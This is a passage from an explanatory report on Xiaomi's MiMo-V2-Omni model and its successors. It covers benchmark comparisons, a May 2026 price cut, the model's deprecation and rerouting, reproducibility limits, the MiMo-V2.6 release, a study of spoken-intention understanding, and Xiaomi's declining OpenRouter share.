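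| IFBench | 67.3 | 67.1 |
| LCR | 63.7 | 62.7 |
| Intelligence Index | 44.9 | 49 |

MiMo-V2.5 was better at programming, command-line work and very hard questions. The differences in graduate-level science and instruction following were too small to mean much. A context window four times as long did not improve its reasoning over long texts, though the test may not have needed the extra room.

Xiaomi said that MiMo-V2.5 also beat MiMo-V2-Pro on agent tests such as Claw-Eval. If Xiaomi used the same version of Claw-Eval as in March, MiMo-V2.5 would have scored above 61.5, compared with 54.8 for MiMo-V2-Omni.

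All the tests in the table use text, so they don't show whether MiMo-V2.5 "comprehensively" surpassed MiMo-V2-Omni in perception, as Xiaomi claimed. In its announcement, Xiaomi supports the claim with tests of pictures, charts and video, but none of sound alone. In its description of MiMo-V2.5, OpenRouter claims an advantage only in "image and video understanding tasks".

### The price cut

On 27 May Xiaomi permanently cut the prices of the V2.5 models by up to 99 per cent. Caixin's *Xiaomi Slashes AI Model API Prices by 99% to Match DeepSeek* (2026) reported that the new rates matched DeepSeek's and risked restarting a price war as the industry was turning towards higher prices. MiMo-V2.5's input price fell by 65 per cent to $0.14, and its output price by 86 per cent to $0.28. The 99 per cent cut probably applied to cached input in long requests.

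Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5 Series Price Adjustment Announcement* (2026) attributes the cut to better caching. Sliding-window layers don't need older data, so by not keeping it, Xiaomi's engineers could cache nearly five times as many tokens and moved only about a seventh as much data between types of memory. This explanation is plausible for a design in which most layers use a sliding window, although matching DeepSeek's prices may have been just as important to Xiaomi.

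Agents benefited most because they resend so much input. Vantage's figures for MiMo-V2.6-Flash, which kept MiMo-V2.5's prices, imply that cached input cost about $0.003 per million tokens. At MiMo-V2.5's prices, the run that cost 39 cents with MiMo-V2-Omni would have cost about 6 cents.

MiMo-V2-Omni stayed at its old price, and by late May there was little reason to choose it over its successor, which was cheaper and took the same kinds of input. The successor was then processing 143 billion tokens a week on OpenRouter, 14 times as many as MiMo-V2-Omni.

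### The shutdown

Xiaomi ended the service in two steps. From midnight on 1 June, Beijing time, it sent every request for MiMo-V2-Omni to MiMo-V2.5 and charged the lower price, so MiMo-V2-Omni itself had answered requests for only 74 days. From midnight on 30 June, requests for MiMo-V2-Omni returned an error. Xiaomi shut down MiMo-V2-Pro, MiMo-V2-Flash and MiMo-V2-TTS at the same time.

Xiaomi wrote in *Model Deprecation* that it withdrew the model because the new version had "comprehensively outperformed" it. The scores above broadly support this for text, though not on every test. Xiaomi gave no commercial reason, but running a separate model also takes hardware and maintenance, which are hard to justify for so few paying users.

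The change was convenient for most customers. Xiaomi said the settings were fully compatible, and their bills went down. But developers who had tuned an agent to MiMo-V2-Omni's behavior got a different model on 1 June, whether or not they had tested it, and the new model might click more readily or ask for confirmation less often. The rerouting also affects research, because anyone who tested "mimo-v2-omni" in June was testing MiMo-V2.5.

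### Why nobody can repeat the results

Since Xiaomi never released the weights, nobody outside the company can run MiMo-V2-Omni now. Researchers can't stop the dashcam video at 00:15 to test whether the model predicts the SUV, or repeat the phone order 20 times to measure how often the model fails. They also can't check the audio scores that appear only in Xiaomi's charts.

The launch version is even harder to assess. The demonstrations and most of Xiaomi's scores date from 19 March or earlier, and outsiders had just over a week to test that version before the update.

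Because MiMo-V2.5 has open weights, anyone with suitable hardware can still run it, even though Xiaomi withdrew it from its own service on 21 October after rerouting requests for a week. Vultr's instructions for running it use four of Nvidia's data-centre processors. Open weights for V2-Omni would have allowed new trials with the same model, which is enough to estimate a failure rate. The browser demonstrations still could not have been repeated exactly, because JD.com and TikTok change their pages and sellers bargain differently.

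Xiaomi could still help by releasing the old weights, or at least the full records of the demonstrations and tests. The records would let others check the scoring, but not test the model on new questions.

### MiMo-V2.6

Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.6-Pro and the smaller MiMo-V2.6-Flash on 21 September, again with open weights under the MIT licence. Both accept text, images, video and audio, whereas MiMo-V2-Pro and MiMo-V2.5-Pro accepted only text. In the washing machine example, MiMo-V2.6-Pro could both read E18 on the display and plan the repair.

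The main change in training was much more reinforcement learning. Franzen (2026) wrote in *'Better than DeepSeek'* that each of 30 training steps started from 1,568 tasks, with 16 attempts at each, for a total of about 750,000 attempts per model. Many attempts were more than 100,000 tokens long. Xiaomi put the cost at $2.62 million for Pro and $850,000 for Flash, and the process took less than six days. For Pro, generating the attempts cost about as much as updating the model, and grading them accounted for another eighth of the total.

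MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46 on the Artificial Analysis index, narrowly the highest of any open-weight model at the time. TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources MiMo-V2.6 models after scaling reinforcement learning* (2026) gives 45 for Zhipu's GLM-5.3, 44 for Kimi K3 and 53 for the leading closed models. MiMo-V2-Omni's estimated score on a similar version of the index is 24.

When Xiaomi withdrew MiMo-V2.5 from the service a month later, its users moved to MiMo-V2.6-Flash. TechNode's *Xiaomi retires MiMo-V2.5 models as API service shifts to multimodal replacements* (2026) reported that the new series kept the old prices.

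### Did hearing improve?

In *Can Omni-modal LLMs Understand Spoken Intentions?* (November 2026), Xin, Wang and colleagues tested how 30 model configurations, including MiMo-V2.5 and MiMo-V2.6, respond to spoken requests. They used 1,000 short video scenes in Chinese and English, generated from scripts with the speech as part of the scene. The model receives no written question. It has to work out whether someone is asking it for help, and then either answer or stay silent.

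In one scene, a user asks what to do next with a wet watercolour. An art teacher off screen has just told the class to keep the board tilted and watch the paint flow, and someone else has said it is raining. A good answer follows the teacher's instruction and ignores the comment about rain.

When an answer is needed, its score is:

score = L × I × (1 + C) / 2

L is 1 if the answer is in the user's language, I is 1 if it addresses the right request in a suitable way, and C is 1 if the advice fits the scene. Each is 0 otherwise. An answer that understands the request but gives bad advice therefore earns half a point. When the model should stay silent, it earns the point only if it does.

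| Part of the test | MiMo-V2.5 | MiMo-V2.6-Flash | MiMo-V2.6-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 scenes | 50.2 | 47.6 | 50.0 |
| Telling whether speech is meant for the assistant | 40.5 | 36.5 | 35.1 |
| Requests that the user may withdraw | 60.8 | 56.6 | 66.3 |
| Requests that depend on a later event | 57.3 | 62.1 | 72.6 |
| Requests involving several people's needs | 16.7 | 5.6 | 7.4 |

The MiMo-V2.6 models showed no overall gain over MiMo-V2.5. MiMo-V2.6-Flash is the fairest comparison because it is about the same size as MiMo-V2.5, and it scored 2.6 points lower. With 1,000 scenes, each overall score has a standard error of up to 1.6 points, so the drop could be due to chance. MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored about the same as MiMo-V2.5 despite being more than three times as large. The best model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 59.6.

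The larger model did get better at waiting for an event, such as a spill the user had asked to hear about. All three were poor at recognising when people were talking to each other, which is a practical problem for an agent that can spend money. A model that never spoke would have scored 50 on that part of the test, more than any of them.

The study does not test hearing separately, since a model can catch every word and still misjudge who is speaking to whom or miss something in the picture. MiMo-V2.6's encoders may process sound better than the scores indicate. But its reinforcement learning had no separate category for sound, so it would not be surprising if its hearing had not improved. Running a test such as MMAU-Pro on both generations would show more clearly whether it had.

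Xin and colleagues ran the MiMo models from their published weights on their own hardware, so they could include MiMo-V2.5 whether or not Xiaomi still served it. They did not test MiMo-V2-Omni. It remains unknown whether hearing improved between that model and MiMo-V2.5.

### Where Xiaomi stood in December 2026

By December, MiMo-V2.6-Flash accepted the same four kinds of input as MiMo-V2-Omni and had a context window four times as long, for about a third of the input price and a seventh of the output price. MiMo-V2.6-Pro was still a strong open-weight model, but the best closed models had moved further ahead. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the index in November, 19 points above Pro's score in September, but the exact gap is uncertain because the index changed slightly in between.

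Xiaomi had also lost ground with developers on OpenRouter. Vantage estimates that its models processed about 21 per cent of the service's tokens on their best day in late July, about 7 per cent in early October and little more than 1 per cent in the last week of November. OpenRouter's total traffic grew that autumn, but Xiaomi's volume also fell, from more than 1.5 trillion tokens a day to less than 0.6 trillion. One cause may be the end of a discount on MiMo-V2.6-Flash, which OpenRouter listed at $0.10 per million input tokens in late October and which was back to $0.14 a month later. Newer competitors probably took some of the traffic too, just as a free Qwen model had overtaken MiMo-V2-Pro in April.
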